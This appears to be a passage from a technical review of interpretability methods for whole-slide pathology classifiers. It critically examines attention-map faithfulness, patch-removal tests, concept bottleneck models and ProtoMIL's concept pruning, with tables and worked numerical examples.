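| Camelyon16, attention map | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.948 | 0.917 |

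The extra training evidently doesn't reduce accuracy and may improve it on the harder tasks, though the TP53 results varied by about 0.04 between data splits. The cosine version was the most accurate on TP53 and BRACS, but its map matched the tumours on Camelyon16 less well than ordinary attention did. The extra training also improved Transformer attention maps only slightly. On Camelyon16, a standard Transformer aggregator had an AUC of 0.999, but its attention map scored only 0.282 against the tumour outlines, and the extra training raised that to 0.326.

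To test faithfulness, the researchers removed patches in order of importance from bags that each model had classified correctly. Confidence fell smoothly for CAR-MIL and CIA-MIL but sometimes rose for ordinary attention MIL. However, they ranked CAR-MIL's patches by the gap between its two attention maps, not by the weights in the main map. This gap can be positive or negative, unlike the ordinary attention weights they compared it with. The smooth fall therefore supports the gap as an explanation, but it doesn't show whether the main map alone has become more faithful.

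The comparison also changes both the model and the ranking, so a steeper fall could mean either that CAR-MIL's map is better or that its prediction depends on fewer patches. Ranking both models' patches by signed contribution, $a_k s_k$, would have distinguished between these explanations.

Those contributions are also the main alternative to retraining. CAR-MIL's two maps can separate tissue that the model favours from tissue it could have favoured instead, but all classes share one pair of maps. On BRACS, shifting attention to the second map raised different classes on different slides, and no single class dominated, so a reader can't tell which diagnosis a patch in that map supports. Both networks also still score each patch by itself, so a 4 gets the same raw score whether or not its bag contains a 3. An ordinary attention model with a linear head already provides a signed contribution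 for every patch and class, as does the formula in the supplement, and neither needs a second network.

### Deciding from a handful of patches

Another approach trains the model to rely on less tissue. Jung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *ReaMIL*, add a small selection network to a Transformer aggregator. It gives every patch a gate value between 0 and 1. Multiplying the patch vectors by their gates produces a "keep" bag, and multiplying them by one minus the gates produces a "drop" bag. The same model classifies the full slide and both of these bags, and training combines five terms:

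- **Full slide:** the usual classification loss.
- **Sufficiency:** the keep bag should give the true class a probability of at least a threshold $\tau$.
- **Exclusion:** the drop bag should give the true class a probability no higher than a second threshold.
- **Contiguity:** the selected patches should lie close together.
- **Budget:** the average gate value should be small.

To measure the result, Jung and colleagues rank the patches by the selection network's scores and reveal them to the model one by one. If $p_y(K)$ is the probability of the true class with the top $K$ patches, the minimal sufficient number is

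$$\mathrm{MSK}(\tau) = \min\{K : p_y(K) \ge \tau\}.$$

With $\tau = 0.9$, the average was 8.2 patches for lung cancer subtypes, 16.0 for breast cancer subtypes and 7.2 for distinguishing clinically significant prostate cancer from the rest. Lung slides have about 6,000 patches, so 8.2 patches are roughly 0.14 per cent of the tissue. AUC rose from 0.969 to 0.983 on lung, from 0.897 to 0.904 on breast and from 0.985 to 0.989 on prostate.

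These counts record only when the probability first reaches 0.9, even if it falls again as more tissue appears. Jung and colleagues also report the average height of the whole curve, which was 0.864 for lung. That average would be higher if every slide had passed 0.9 after a few patches and stayed there, so some slides must have fallen back or never reached the threshold.

Jung and colleagues also report no baseline and consider the measure undefined for models without a selection network, but it can be computed from any ranking of patches, including one by attention or by Single. Ordinary models may need few patches too. Li and Su found that sets of eight patches were often enough for a standard attention model on BRACS, and a single tumour patch was enough for some of Kaczmarzyk and colleagues' models.

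Li and Su propose a similar method, GCE-MIL, which trains a model so that the selected patches are sufficient and necessary for the prediction, and a discrete set of patches works nearly as well as the continuous weights it came from. Across nine aggregators and nine datasets, the average F1 score rose by 0.024, and removing the selected patches harmed predictions two to four times as much as before.

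### Whether removal is a fair test of such models

In an ablation on the lung slides, ReaMIL's selection network kept about 0.2 per cent of the tissue, roughly a dozen patches. Given only the other 99.8 per cent, the model assigned the true class a probability of 0.000. Since the task has only two classes, it must have been certain of the wrong subtype. This is odd because a lung tumour usually fills far more than a dozen patches, so in most cases the remaining tissue presumably still contained plenty of tumour of the correct subtype.

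Jung and colleagues take the result as confirmation that the selected patches capture the diagnostic signal, but the model may have learned to recognise a drop bag instead. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows that recognising altered inputs can inflate scores on text. Its method adds a detector that recognises whether a text is complete, contains only the highlighted words or has had them removed, and then sets the confidence to whatever scores best. On film reviews with attention as the explanation, the loss of confidence after removing the highlighted words rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the explanations hadn't changed. Even randomly highlighted words reached 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME without this method.

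ReaMIL has no such detector, but it trains one model on all three kinds of bag and rewards it for treating them differently. The removal result still shows that the model's output depends on those patches, but it can't establish that the model uses them on a full slide for the reason a pathologist would assume. A model that reverses its diagnosis when a dozen patches are missing may also be less safe than one that can rely on the rest of the tumour.

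Removal is therefore still a fair test of what a model trained on removal depends on, but a poor way to rank that model against one trained normally, because only the first was trained on the change being tested. Patch flipping can still compare several maps of the same retrained model. To compare different models, researchers need changes that training didn't include, such as copying the selected patches into other slides, or planting a cue and checking whether the map highlights it. Neither *CAR-MIL* nor Jung and colleagues report such a test.

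### Attention trained towards a bell curve

Developers can also guide attention with an assumption about where lesions lie. Harvey and colleagues' Normal Guidance does this for CT scans, where a lesion in one slice usually continues into the next. During training, it computes the mean and variance of the slice position under the current attention weights, then penalises the weights for departing from a bell curve with that mean and variance. The curve can be centred anywhere in the scan, depending on where the image evidence is.

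The table gives the AUC for finding the injured or diseased slices and for classifying whole scans.

| Scan | Slices, attention MIL | Slices, with guidance | Scans, plain averaging | Scans, attention MIL | Scans, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.736 | 0.871 | 0.920 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| Chest | 0.558 | 0.866 | 0.669 | 0.664 | 0.678 |
| Abdomen | 0.526 | 0.663 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.651 |

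Localisation on the chest scans improved greatly, while classification hardly changed. Plain averaging, which has no attention map, classified the scans almost as well. The attention weights could evidently change a lot with little effect on accuracy, as one would expect if the predictions depended little on them. Better localisation helps a radiologist find the lesion, but it is not the same as better faithfulness, and Harvey and colleagues say their method doesn't make the attended slices causally responsible for the prediction. The same distinction applies when developers train attention on pathologists' marks.

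### Testing whether a bright patch is abnormal

Hashimoto and colleagues keep the training objective unchanged and add a statistical test after training. For each patch whose raw attention score exceeds a threshold, they find the most similar patches in a collection of normal tissue, choose the most central of these as a reference, and measure the distance between the patch and the reference. The null hypothesis is that the two differ only by random noise.

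An ordinary significance test assumes that someone chose the patch before seeing the data. Here the patch is tested because it received high attention, which may be due to noise that made it look unusual. Suppose 4 per cent of normal patches lie at least as far from their reference as the observed one, but only the most distant 10 per cent receive enough attention to be tested. Then 40 per cent of the normal patches that are tested lie at least that far away, so the correct p-value is 0.40, whereas the ordinary test would give 0.04.

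Selective inference corrects for this by comparing the patch only with outcomes that would have led to the same test. Hashimoto and colleagues fix the direction of the difference between patch and reference and vary its length. At each length, they check whether the patch would still pass the attention threshold and whether the procedure would still pick the same reference. The p-value is the probability of a length at least as large as the observed one, counting only lengths that pass both checks.

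In the simulations, the uncorrected test was often too conservative, because choosing a similar reference makes the distance smaller. Its false positive rate rose well above 5 per cent only when the threshold admitted the top 0.01 per cent of normal patches. The corrected test's rate stayed close to 5 per cent throughout.

In Camelyon16 data from one hospital, the corrected test was significant for 3.7 per cent of 297 high-attention patches on normal slides and 57.0 per cent of 1,962 on slides with large metastases. The other 43 per cent of patches on the metastatic slides may be normal tissue that received high attention, or abnormal tissue that the test missed.

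A significant patch does not necessarily influence the prediction. The test doesn't use the prediction head, so its result would be the same if the head ignored the patch. These models also cap how far one patch can outweigh another, so a bright patch may have little more influence than a dark one. Conversely, a patch that decides the prediction may not be significant, as with the normal fat that caused one of Kaczmarzyk and colleagues' models to miss a tumour. A pen mark that never appears in the normal reference slides would probably be highly significant, since the test detects any difference from normal tissue, whether or not it is related to disease.

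## Predicting from measured tissue features and named concepts

Even a faithful heatmap shows only where the evidence is, not whether the model responded to the nuclei, the glands or the stain. Some models reduce this ambiguity by computing their output from named features, so the explanation is a list of those features with a number for each.

### Concepts that a person can correct

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out the general design. One network, $g$, turns the image $x$ into a list of concept values, and another, $f$, computes the prediction from those values alone:

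$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

The image can affect the prediction only through the concepts. A person who disagrees with a concept value can therefore overwrite it and run $f$ again. Unlike HIPPO, which changes the tissue the model receives, this intervention changes the concept values the model computes from that tissue.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on about 36,000 knee X-rays, which the model graded for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, came from radiologists. The typical error was 0.418 with the bottleneck and 0.441 without it. Replacing the model's values for just two concepts with the radiologists' values cut the error to about 0.3. On photographs of 200 bird species, the bottleneck raised the error rate from 17.5 to 19.9 per cent.

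Correction can also fail. When Koh and colleagues trained a version mainly to predict the grade, its concept values matched the radiologists' less well, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error. Correction also helped less when $f$ was linear than when it was a small non-linear network, and they could not explain why. A later study of cancer imaging, *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), replaced wrong concept values with true ones and raised AUC by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. That test assumed that someone knew exactly which values were wrong.

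### Measurements of nuclei

Concept labels are scarce in pathology, so *SI-MIL* (Kapse, Pati and colleagues, 2023) uses measurements made by software instead. Its model has two branches. The deep branch is an additive attention model that takes ordinary patch vectors and selects the 20 patches with the highest attention weights. The linear branch receives only the measurements of those 20 patches.

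A separate network, HoVer-Net, finds the nuclei in each patch and sorts them into five types, including tumour and inflammatory cells. Software then computes 246 measurements per patch. Most describe the size, shape, intensity or texture of one type of nucleus, and the rest describe how the nuclei cluster and how the cell types mix. Kapse and colleagues convert each measurement to one of ten levels, from very low to very high, to limit the effect of HoVer-Net's mistakes.

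If $M_{ij}$ is measurement $j$ on patch $i$, the predicted probability is

$$\hat{Y} = \mathrm{sigm}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{20}\sum_{j} w_j\,\beta_j\,M_{ij} + b\Big).$$

The weight $w_j$ is the same for every slide. The gate $\beta_j$ lies between 0 and 1, and another network computes it from the measurements of all 20 patches. The design pushes about three quarters of the gates towards 0, which keeps the explanation short.

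The branches train together on three losses. Each branch has the usual classification loss, and the third loss penalises the squared difference between their predictions, which pulls the linear branch towards the deep one. Kapse and colleagues add random noise to the attention scores so that the selection changes smoothly during training, because an ordinary top-20 cut-off would block the training signal between the branches. Training can then adjust the deep branch's attention to reduce the linear branch's errors. After training, they discard the deep branch's prediction and keep only its choice of patches.

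The table gives the AUC for distinguishing between two subtypes of lung cancer, between two subtypes of breast cancer, and between colorectal tumours with many mutations and those with few.

| Model | Lung | Breast | Colorectal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep features, not interpretable | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.897 |
| Measurements only, interpretable | 0.837 | 0.914 | 0.720 |
| Deep selection and linear model, trained separately | 0.932 | 0.924 | 0.862 |
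| SI-MIL | 0.941 | 0.968 | 0.910 |

SI-MIL recovered most of the accuracy lost by using measurements alone. The colorectal result is uncertain because only 12 of the 79 test slides had many mutations.

The sum is exact for each slide, but the coefficient of a measurement, $w_j\beta_j$, varies between slides because an unexplained network sets the gate. Kapse and colleagues also tested the model without gates, which fixes the coefficients, and obtained AUCs of 0.935 on lung, 0.981 on breast and 0.857 on colorectal slides. The simpler model was good enough for the two subtyping tasks, and its coefficients are easier to check.

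To evaluate the explanations, a pathologist rated the ten measurements that contributed most on each of 20 breast cancer slides, judging 44.5 per cent highly relevant, 28.3 per cent moderately relevant and 27.2 per cent irrelevant. Kapse and colleagues call this a test of faithfulness, but they define faithfulness as agreement with the expert's reasoning, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. The ratings lack a baseline, since nobody rated ten measurements picked at random.

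Some of the measurements are hard to dispute because a pathologist cannot check them by eye. For example, the explanation of one lung slide included the skewness of the tumour nuclei's solidity and the kurtosis of their area. A pathologist can see that nuclei are large, but not that the distribution of their areas has heavy tails.

### Pathologists' terms scored by a vision-language model

In *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, Sun, Tessier and colleagues kept the two branches but replaced the measurements with phrases that pathologists use. To choose the phrases for their model, Concept MIL, they asked the language model GPT-4o for visible signs of tumour, and a pathologist refined the list. The model uses 13 concepts for Camelyon16, such as "enlarged nuclei" and "disorganized cells", and 14 for PANDA, a collection of 10,616 prostate biopsies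 that it had to classify as tumour or normal.

A vision-language model called CONCH supplies the scores. Its training on pathology images and captions taught it to place an image and a matching text close together in one vector space. The score of concept $c$ on patch $j$, written $f_{jc}$, is the cosine of the angle between the patch's vector and the vector of the phrase "an H&E image of" followed by the concept. (H&E is the standard tissue stain.) Nobody has to label any patches. The contribution of a concept to the logit is

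$$\kappa_c = w_c\,\beta_c\sum_{j=1}^{20} f_{jc},$$

with weights and gates like those in SI-MIL, and the logit is the sum of the contributions plus a constant.

| Model | Camelyon16 accuracy | Camelyon16 AUC | PANDA accuracy | PANDA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention MIL | 0.914 | 0.929 | 0.917 | 0.972 |
| Image branch alone | 0.938 | 0.970 | 0.937 | 0.979 |
| Concept branch alone | 0.623 | 0.688 | 0.900 | 0.955 |
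| Concept MIL | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.927 | 0.977 |

On PANDA, using concepts hardly reduced performance. On Camelyon16, Concept MIL did slightly worse than attention MIL. The concept branch trained alone was barely useful there, given that labeling every test slide normal would give an accuracy of 0.62.

Sun and colleagues then asked three pathologists to look at ten cases from each dataset and choose the five most significant concepts for each. The model's top five concepts overlapped with the three pathologists' choices by 38, 55 and 53 per cent on Camelyon16, and by 25, 45 and 38 per cent on PANDA. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model's concepts align with those of pathologists. But with so few concepts to choose from, random choices would overlap by 38 per cent on Camelyon16 and 36 per cent on PANDA. The model's average on PANDA was also 36 per cent, so the study found no agreement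 beyond chance on that dataset. The overlap between pathologists was higher, at about 62 per cent on Camelyon16 and 49 per cent on PANDA.

The pathologists also said whether they agreed with each prediction. In all four misclassified cases, at least two of them were uncertain and wanted further examination. This is encouraging, but they saw the 20 patches, the prediction and the full list of concepts, but not the contributions, so they could have spotted the mistakes from the patches alone. Sun and colleagues also don't report how often the pathologists were uncertain about correct predictions.

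### One prediction written out

Suppose Concept MIL classifies a lymph-node slide, and nine of the 13 concepts have gates close enough to 0 to ignore. The numbers are made up.

| Concept | Weight $w$ | Gate $\beta$ | Summed score | Contribution $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pleomorphism (nuclei of varied size and shape) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| High nuclear-to-cytoplasmic ratio | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
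| Disorganized cells | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Pale cytoplasm | −0.8 | 0.5 | 3.0 | −1.2 |
| Constant | | | | −5.0 |

The logit is 1.0, a tumour probability of 0.73. A pathologist who looks at the 20 patches may find that the nuclei are quite uniform and dispute the first row, but can't directly correct a cosine of 0.25 per patch. Koh and colleagues had a similar problem with the birds and replaced the model's raw value with one typical of training images with or without the attribute. If patches with uniform nuclei typically have a cosine of 0.15, the summed score falls from 5.0 to 3.0 and the contribution from 3.0 to 1.8. The logit becomes −0.2, and the prediction changes to normal.

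A contribution of 3.0 doesn't mean the concept is present, because uniform nuclei would still contribute 1.8, which the negative constant offsets. The difference of 1.2 better measures what pleomorphism adds on this slide.

The gates complicate the correction further because the gate network takes the concept scores as input. If the lower score also halves the gate, the contribution drops to 0.9 and the probability to 0.25. With the gate fixed, the probability would be 0.45. A tool that lets pathologists edit scores has to specify whether it recomputes the gates after an edit.

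A pathologist could also object to the rule itself, such as pale cytoplasm counting against a tumour. Setting the weight on pale cytoplasm to zero would raise the logit to 2.2, but it would change the model for every patient, so the developers would have to test the change on other slides first. Neither Kapse and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested whether any kind of correction improves their models' predictions.

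### What the choice of patches can hide

The concept terms explain how the model gets its prediction from 20 patches, but not why the deep branch selected those patches out of thousands. If a tumour is small and the deep branch selects only normal tissue, the prediction may be wrong even though every concept score is right. A pathologist who sees only those patches would reach the same wrong conclusion.

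The choice of patches can also bring in information that none of the concepts describe. Suppose most cancer slides come from a hospital with a dark stain, and necrosis (dead tissue) is equally common in slides with and without cancer. The stain affects every patch vector, so the attention network could learn to give more weight to dark patches with high necrosis scores and pale patches with low ones. The linear branch would then receive high necrosis scores for the cancer slides and low scores for the others, and the explanation would attribute the prediction to necrosis even though it depended on the stain.

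Nobody has shown that either model does this, but joint training would reward it. When Kapse and colleagues stopped the linear branch from adjusting the selection, AUC on the breast slides fell from 0.968 to 0.922. They infer that joint training finds tissue that is informative in both kinds of feature. That is plausible, but AUC would fall in the same way if the adjusted selection itself carried extra information. Researchers could test between these explanations by giving the linear branch random patches from inside a pathologist's tumour outline.

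### When a concept score is wrong

Sun and colleagues found that CONCH gave high scores for "fibrous tissue" to patches full of fat cells, so they had a pathologist inspect five high-scoring patches for each concept and removed the concepts that failed. This check catches gross errors, but five high-scoring patches can't show how often CONCH misses a concept or how it scores doubtful cases. Innani and colleagues recommend comparing concept predictions with expert annotations, accounting for how much experts differ, and checking that the scores are consistent across hospitals and scanners.

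These checks are needed even when slide-level accuracy is good. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues combined the SI-MIL design with cosine scores for 989 general pathology terms. The model's average AUC over seven tasks was 0.88. A language model compared written summaries of the most important concepts with descriptions approved by a pathologist. The summaries had an F1 score of 0.11, compared with 0.09 for summaries of randomly chosen terms.

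A little algebra shows how a model can be accurate with the wrong words. If $\mathbf{t}_c$ is the vector of a phrase, $\mathbf{h}$ the vector of a patch (both of length 1) and $v_c$ the coefficient of the concept, then

$$\sum_c v_c\,(\mathbf{t}_c\cdot\mathbf{h}) = \Big(\sum_c v_c\,\mathbf{t}_c\Big)\cdot\mathbf{h}.$$

The concept model in this study is an ordinary linear classifier whose weight vector is a mixture of 768-dimensional phrase vectors. If the 989 phrase vectors point in enough different directions, some mixture of them reproduces any linear classifier, whatever the phrases mean. A list of 13 concepts restricts the model much more, so the near-random result doesn't directly apply to Concept MIL.

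Lazard and colleagues got much better explanations by fitting the concepts jointly, approximating each patch vector as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors with no negative weights. This raised the F1 score to 0.47, with an average AUC of 0.90. The choice of vision-language model also mattered. In a related method that decomposes the vector for the whole slide, the F1 score was 0.50 with PathGen-CLIP-L but only 0.22 with CONCH, the model Concept MIL uses, although both gave accurate classifiers.

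Competition between concepts makes individual scores harder to interpret, however. "Large nuclei" and "enlarged nuclei" are both on the Camelyon16 list, and a sparse method may give one of them the whole score and the other zero, so a zero doesn't mean the feature is absent. With ordinary cosine scores, a pathologist who wants to correct one of these concepts has to correct the other too.

Scores can also go wrong when a model learns them from the slide labels, because they may encode the diagnosis itself, a problem called concept leakage. *PA-MIL* (Yang, Liu and Wang, 2026) reports it in a model that learns scores for named tissue features, guided by text descriptions and gene activity. With a common activation function, the scores for "papillary structures" and "keratinization" captured much of the difference between two lung cancers. After standardising the scores within each slide, the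 researchers no longer saw any leakage. But they say this spreads the leaked signal over all the features, so the leakage could still be present but harder to see.

SI-MIL and Concept MIL avoid this form of leakage because they fix their scores before training. Concept MIL's lists still have a simpler version of the problem, because they include "tumor cells" for Camelyon16 and "neoplastic cells" for PANDA. Explaining that a slide contains a tumour because it contains tumour cells gives a pathologist nothing to check. Lazard and colleagues removed diagnostic terms such as "carcinoma" from their list.

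### When the deciding feature is missing

If a model's feature list omits a relevant feature, the model will use listed features that correlate with it. Pathologists recognise squamous lung cancer by keratin and by bridges between cells, and adenocarcinoma by glands. SI-MIL measures only nuclei, yet it separates the two with an AUC of 0.941. Its explanation may describe the model accurately but omit every feature a pathologist would use. Innani and colleagues warn that fixed lists may also miss patterns made up of several features.

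Gaps in the concept list limit what a person can correct. Concept MIL lists large nuclei, dividing cells and the remains of dead cells as signs of a tumour, but all three also occur in germinal centres, the normal lymph-node structures behind several of Additive MIL's false positives. If the model classifies a germinal centre as cancer, its scores for these concepts may all be correct. The list has no entry for germinal centres, so a pathologist who recognises one can change the prediction only by entering false values.

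Lazard and colleagues measured the effect of gaps in their concept list by adding concepts it lacked. For liver cell cancer, where seven were missing, the share of known features that the explanation recovered rose from 0.48 to 0.81. The average over all 11 cancer types rose only from 0.60 to 0.68. A longer list was not enough to improve the explanations, which were no better with 3,346 terms than with 989.

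Koh and colleagues suggest adding a direct path from the image to the prediction, so the model can use features missing from the concept list. But this path may also carry information about the listed concepts, in which case correcting a concept no longer removes its whole influence. Lazard and colleagues' slide-level method takes an ordinary attention model with a linear head and splits its logit into concept contributions, a constant and a residual that shows what the concepts can't account for. Dropping the residual lowered the average AUC only from 0.95 to 0.93, but for one molecular subtype of breast cancer the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.86. A large residual suggests that the named concepts don't fully explain the prediction, though part of it comes from the adjustment that aligns image vectors with text vectors.

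## ProtoMIL: pathologists switching off learned concepts

SI-MIL and Concept MIL need someone to write the list of features before training. A sparse autoencoder can learn the list from data instead, and pathologists can name the features afterwards. It is a network that rewrites each vector as a small number of active features. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied one to the output of a pathology encoder. Susu Sun, Dominique van Midden and colleagues then used the same idea to build ProtoMIL, a slide classifier, in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*. ProtoMIL lets a pathologist permanently switch off a concept, for instance because it responds to pen ink.

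### From 512 numbers to 74 concepts

ProtoMIL starts from the patch vectors of CONCH, the model behind Concept MIL's scores. Each vector $\mathbf{x}$ has 512 numbers. The autoencoder turns it into 2,048 activations $h_i$ and then tries to rebuild the vector from them:

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{2048} h_i\,\mathbf{f}_i .$$

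ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a fixed direction among the 512 numbers, and $h_i$ is the amount of that direction in the patch. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert_1, \qquad \lambda = 0.0003 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the activations, so an activation stays nonzero only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. Neither term refers to pathology or requires a direction to make sense to a person.

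Sun, van Midden and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 3 million patches from Camelyon16 and 4.7 million from PANDA. Each patch activated ten concepts on average, and only 74 of the 2,048 concepts were ever active, few enough for a pathologist to inspect them all. But sparse autoencoders usually have more concepts than their input has dimensions, so that they can separate features the encoder has mixed together. ProtoMIL instead compresses 512 dimensions into 74 active concepts. The classifier never receives the information those concepts leave out, and the researchers don't report the reconstruction error.

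A larger autoencoder kept far more concepts. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) trained one with 40,960 possible concepts on more than 120 million patches from 32 cancer types. Its reconstructions explain over 80 per cent of the variance in the original vectors. It allows 30 active concepts per patch, and about 10,000 concepts are active more than 0.1 per cent of the time, which is too many for a pathologist to inspect one by one.

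### Names from the ten strongest patches

To name the concepts, Sun, van Midden and colleagues drew 10,000 normal and 10,000 tumour patches from the training slides. For each concept, they picked the ten patches with the highest activation and asked pathologists to describe what those patches had in common. The names include "fatty tissue with lymphocytic cells" and "blue ink". A pathologist judged that 75 per cent of the concepts found on Camelyon16 and 86 per cent of those on PANDA had a single meaning.

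Up to a quarter of the concepts mix several features, and their names can mislead. One of the four most influential concepts on a Camelyon16 slide in the paper has a name that gives two alternatives, solid sheets of tumour cells or tumour surrounded by stroma. A pathologist who sees a large contribution from this concept can't tell which of the two the model detected.

A concept's ten strongest patches also reveal little about its weaker activations, which make up most of what the classifier receives. A concept whose ten strongest patches all show blue ink might respond faintly to dark nuclei in thousands of others. Kim and colleagues found that such examples were often not enough for interpreting concepts in tissue, so they added an image generator that turns patch vectors back into pictures. They raised one concept's activation step by step and had pathologists watch what changed. Raising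 a "lymphocyte" concept, for instance, added more lymphocytes to the picture. This helps separate features that tend to occur together, provided the generator draws what the vector encodes and doesn't add other features that usually appear alongside it.

### A slide's logit as a sum of concepts

ProtoMIL feeds the activations into an attention model with a linear head. If $h_{pi}$ is the activation of concept $i$ on patch $p$, $a_p$ the patch's attention weight and $w_{ci}$ the head's weight for class $c$, the logit is

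$$\hat{Y}_c = \sum_i \kappa_{ci} + b_c, \qquad \kappa_{ci} = \sum_{p=1}^{N} w_{ci}\,a_p\,h_{pi} .$$

The term $\kappa_{ci}$ is the concept's contribution to the slide's logit. Unlike Concept MIL, ProtoMIL sums over every patch and uses the same head weights for every slide, so its explanation has fewer hidden parts. For each slide, ProtoMIL shows the attention map, the largest contributions and the ten patches that illustrate each concept.

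Only the attention weights remain opaque. The attention network takes the same concept activations as input, so a concept can influence the logit through its own term in the sum and also by moving attention between patches, an effect the formula leaves out.

Suppose a slide has two patches and the model has two concepts, "tumour" and "marker". Patch 1 has a tumour activation of 2 and a marker activation of 1, and both activations are 0 in patch 2. The head gives tumour a weight of 1 and marker a weight of 0. A patch's raw attention score is three times its marker activation.

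| | Attention on patch 1 | Tumour contribution | Marker contribution | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original slide | 0.953 | 1.905 | 0 | 1.905 |
| Marker set to zero | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The marker contributes exactly 0 to the logit, yet setting it to zero nearly halves the logit, because the model uses the marker to select which patch to attend to. If the head had a constant of −1.5, setting the marker to zero would change the prediction from tumour to normal. The explanation would attribute the whole logit to tumour tissue, so a pathologist would have no reason to suspect the marker.

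Switching the concept off and rerunning the model reveals the effect, as in the second row. Integrated gradients also captures the effect when applied to the concept activations of the whole bag, where it would assign 1.570 of the logit to tumour and 0.335 to the marker. Kim and colleagues use integrated gradients to rank the concepts behind a model that detects metastases. Switching off the top five changed the prediction from tumour to normal in more than 80 per cent of 1,000 images that the model had classified as tumour.

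### How comparable the accuracy is

Sun, van Midden and colleagues compared ProtoMIL with four models that use the CONCH vectors directly. The task was to tell tumour slides from normal ones, on the official Camelyon16 test set and on a tenth of the PANDA biopsies.

| Model | Camelyon16 accuracy | Camelyon16 AUC | PANDA accuracy | PANDA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention MIL | 0.922 | 0.908 | 0.892 | 0.953 |
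| CLAM | 0.915 | 0.966 | 0.884 | 0.979 |
| TransMIL (a Transformer) | 0.938 | 0.950 | 0.939 | 0.977 |
| Additive MIL | 0.875 | 0.883 | 0.905 | 0.958 |
| ProtoMIL | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.970 |
| ProtoMIL, concepts removed | 0.926 | 0.913 | 0.916 | 0.964 |

The preprint and the final paper report these same numbers, and both describe ProtoMIL's performance as comparable to the state of the art. That description is fair when ProtoMIL is compared with plain attention MIL, and ProtoMIL did better than Additive MIL on all four measures. It is generous when the comparison is with CLAM, the best model on Camelyon16. ProtoMIL's AUC of 0.918 means that, given one tumour slide and one normal slide, it ranks them in the wrong order 8.2 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for CLAM, which has an AUC of 0.966.

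Chance could explain part of the gap. With so few test slides, an AUC near 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.03, and the table has no error bars. The Concept MIL paper's AUCs for attention MIL on the same two collections were about 0.02 higher than the values here. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in this table are therefore not worth interpreting.

### Switching concepts off and retraining

A pathologist inspected the 74 concepts and found that five represented artefacts: blue ink, yellow ink, pen marks, black pigment and out-of-focus tissue. Sun, van Midden and colleagues also averaged each concept's contribution over the whole PANDA dataset. Three of the ten concepts with the largest averages had no diagnostic content. One was the out-of-focus concept, and the other two responded to the edge of the tissue. The researchers set the activations of the artefact and edge concepts to zero on every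 patch and retrained ProtoMIL.

ProtoMIL seems to have lost very little performance without these concepts. On Camelyon16, accuracy rose from 0.907 to 0.926 and AUC fell from 0.918 to 0.913. On PANDA, accuracy stayed at 0.916 and AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.964. The apparent gain in accuracy on Camelyon16 amounts to two or three slides out of 129. No whole number of correct slides gives 0.926 (119 gives 0.922 and 120 gives 0.930), so the figure may be an average over several runs or an error.

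That result has two possible explanations. The first model may have used the edge of the tissue as a shortcut, which the second replaced with real evidence, or the concepts may never have mattered much. A concept can have a large average contribution without helping to separate the classes. Every biopsy has an edge, so an edge concept could add 2 to the tumour logit on every slide, with or without cancer. It would then top the list while acting as a constant. To find shortcuts, one would compare a concept's contributions between tumour slides and normal slides, or remove it from the first model and see which predictions change.

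The ranking would also miss a concept like the marker in the example, whose contribution is 0. Inspecting all 74 concepts protects against this, at least for artefacts that have a concept of their own. Because ProtoMIL sets a concept's activation to zero before the attention network receives it, switching the concept off also removes its influence on attention.

Koh and colleagues tested corrections that change a concept value for one patient and leave the model unchanged. In ProtoMIL, the pathologist instead excludes a concept permanently, and retraining changes the model's weights for all patients. ProtoMIL's structure would also allow corrections to a single slide, but the paper tests only permanent exclusion.

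### The reviewers' objections

The conference that accepted *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* published the paper's three reviews, which recommended a weak reject, a weak accept and an accept. The reviewer who recommended the accept raised the sharpest objection, writing that a retrained network naturally doesn't base its predictions on the removed concepts, since "they are no longer there". The reviewer also pointed out that whether a concept is spurious depends on the data and the task, asked for a test on an outside dataset, and called the results incomplete without standard deviations or confidence intervals.

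Another reviewer objected that a person has to prune the concepts and that the paper didn't compare ProtoMIL with other concept models. The reviewer also suggested a stress test with added artefacts, but conceded that it might be too much for a conference paper.

In reply, the researchers promised training times, a comparison with Concept MIL, and a fuller discussion of future work that would include tests with artificial shortcuts. They did not answer the main objection directly. The final paper gives the training times (about 5.5 hours for Camelyon16 and 25 for PANDA), but it doesn't include Concept MIL in its results table or mention artificial shortcuts in its plans for future work.

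The objection is correct about the evidence, because the paper's charts of contributions after the intervention could not have shown any artefact concepts. The intervention is still useful, since it guarantees that the model can't use the blue-ink concept, and an ordinary attention model offers no such guarantee. The paper doesn't establish whether information about ink still reaches the model through the other concepts, or whether the new model does better on slides where ink and diagnosis are no longer correlated. The first could be checked by training a small classifier to detect ink from the remaining activations, and the second requires data without that correlation.

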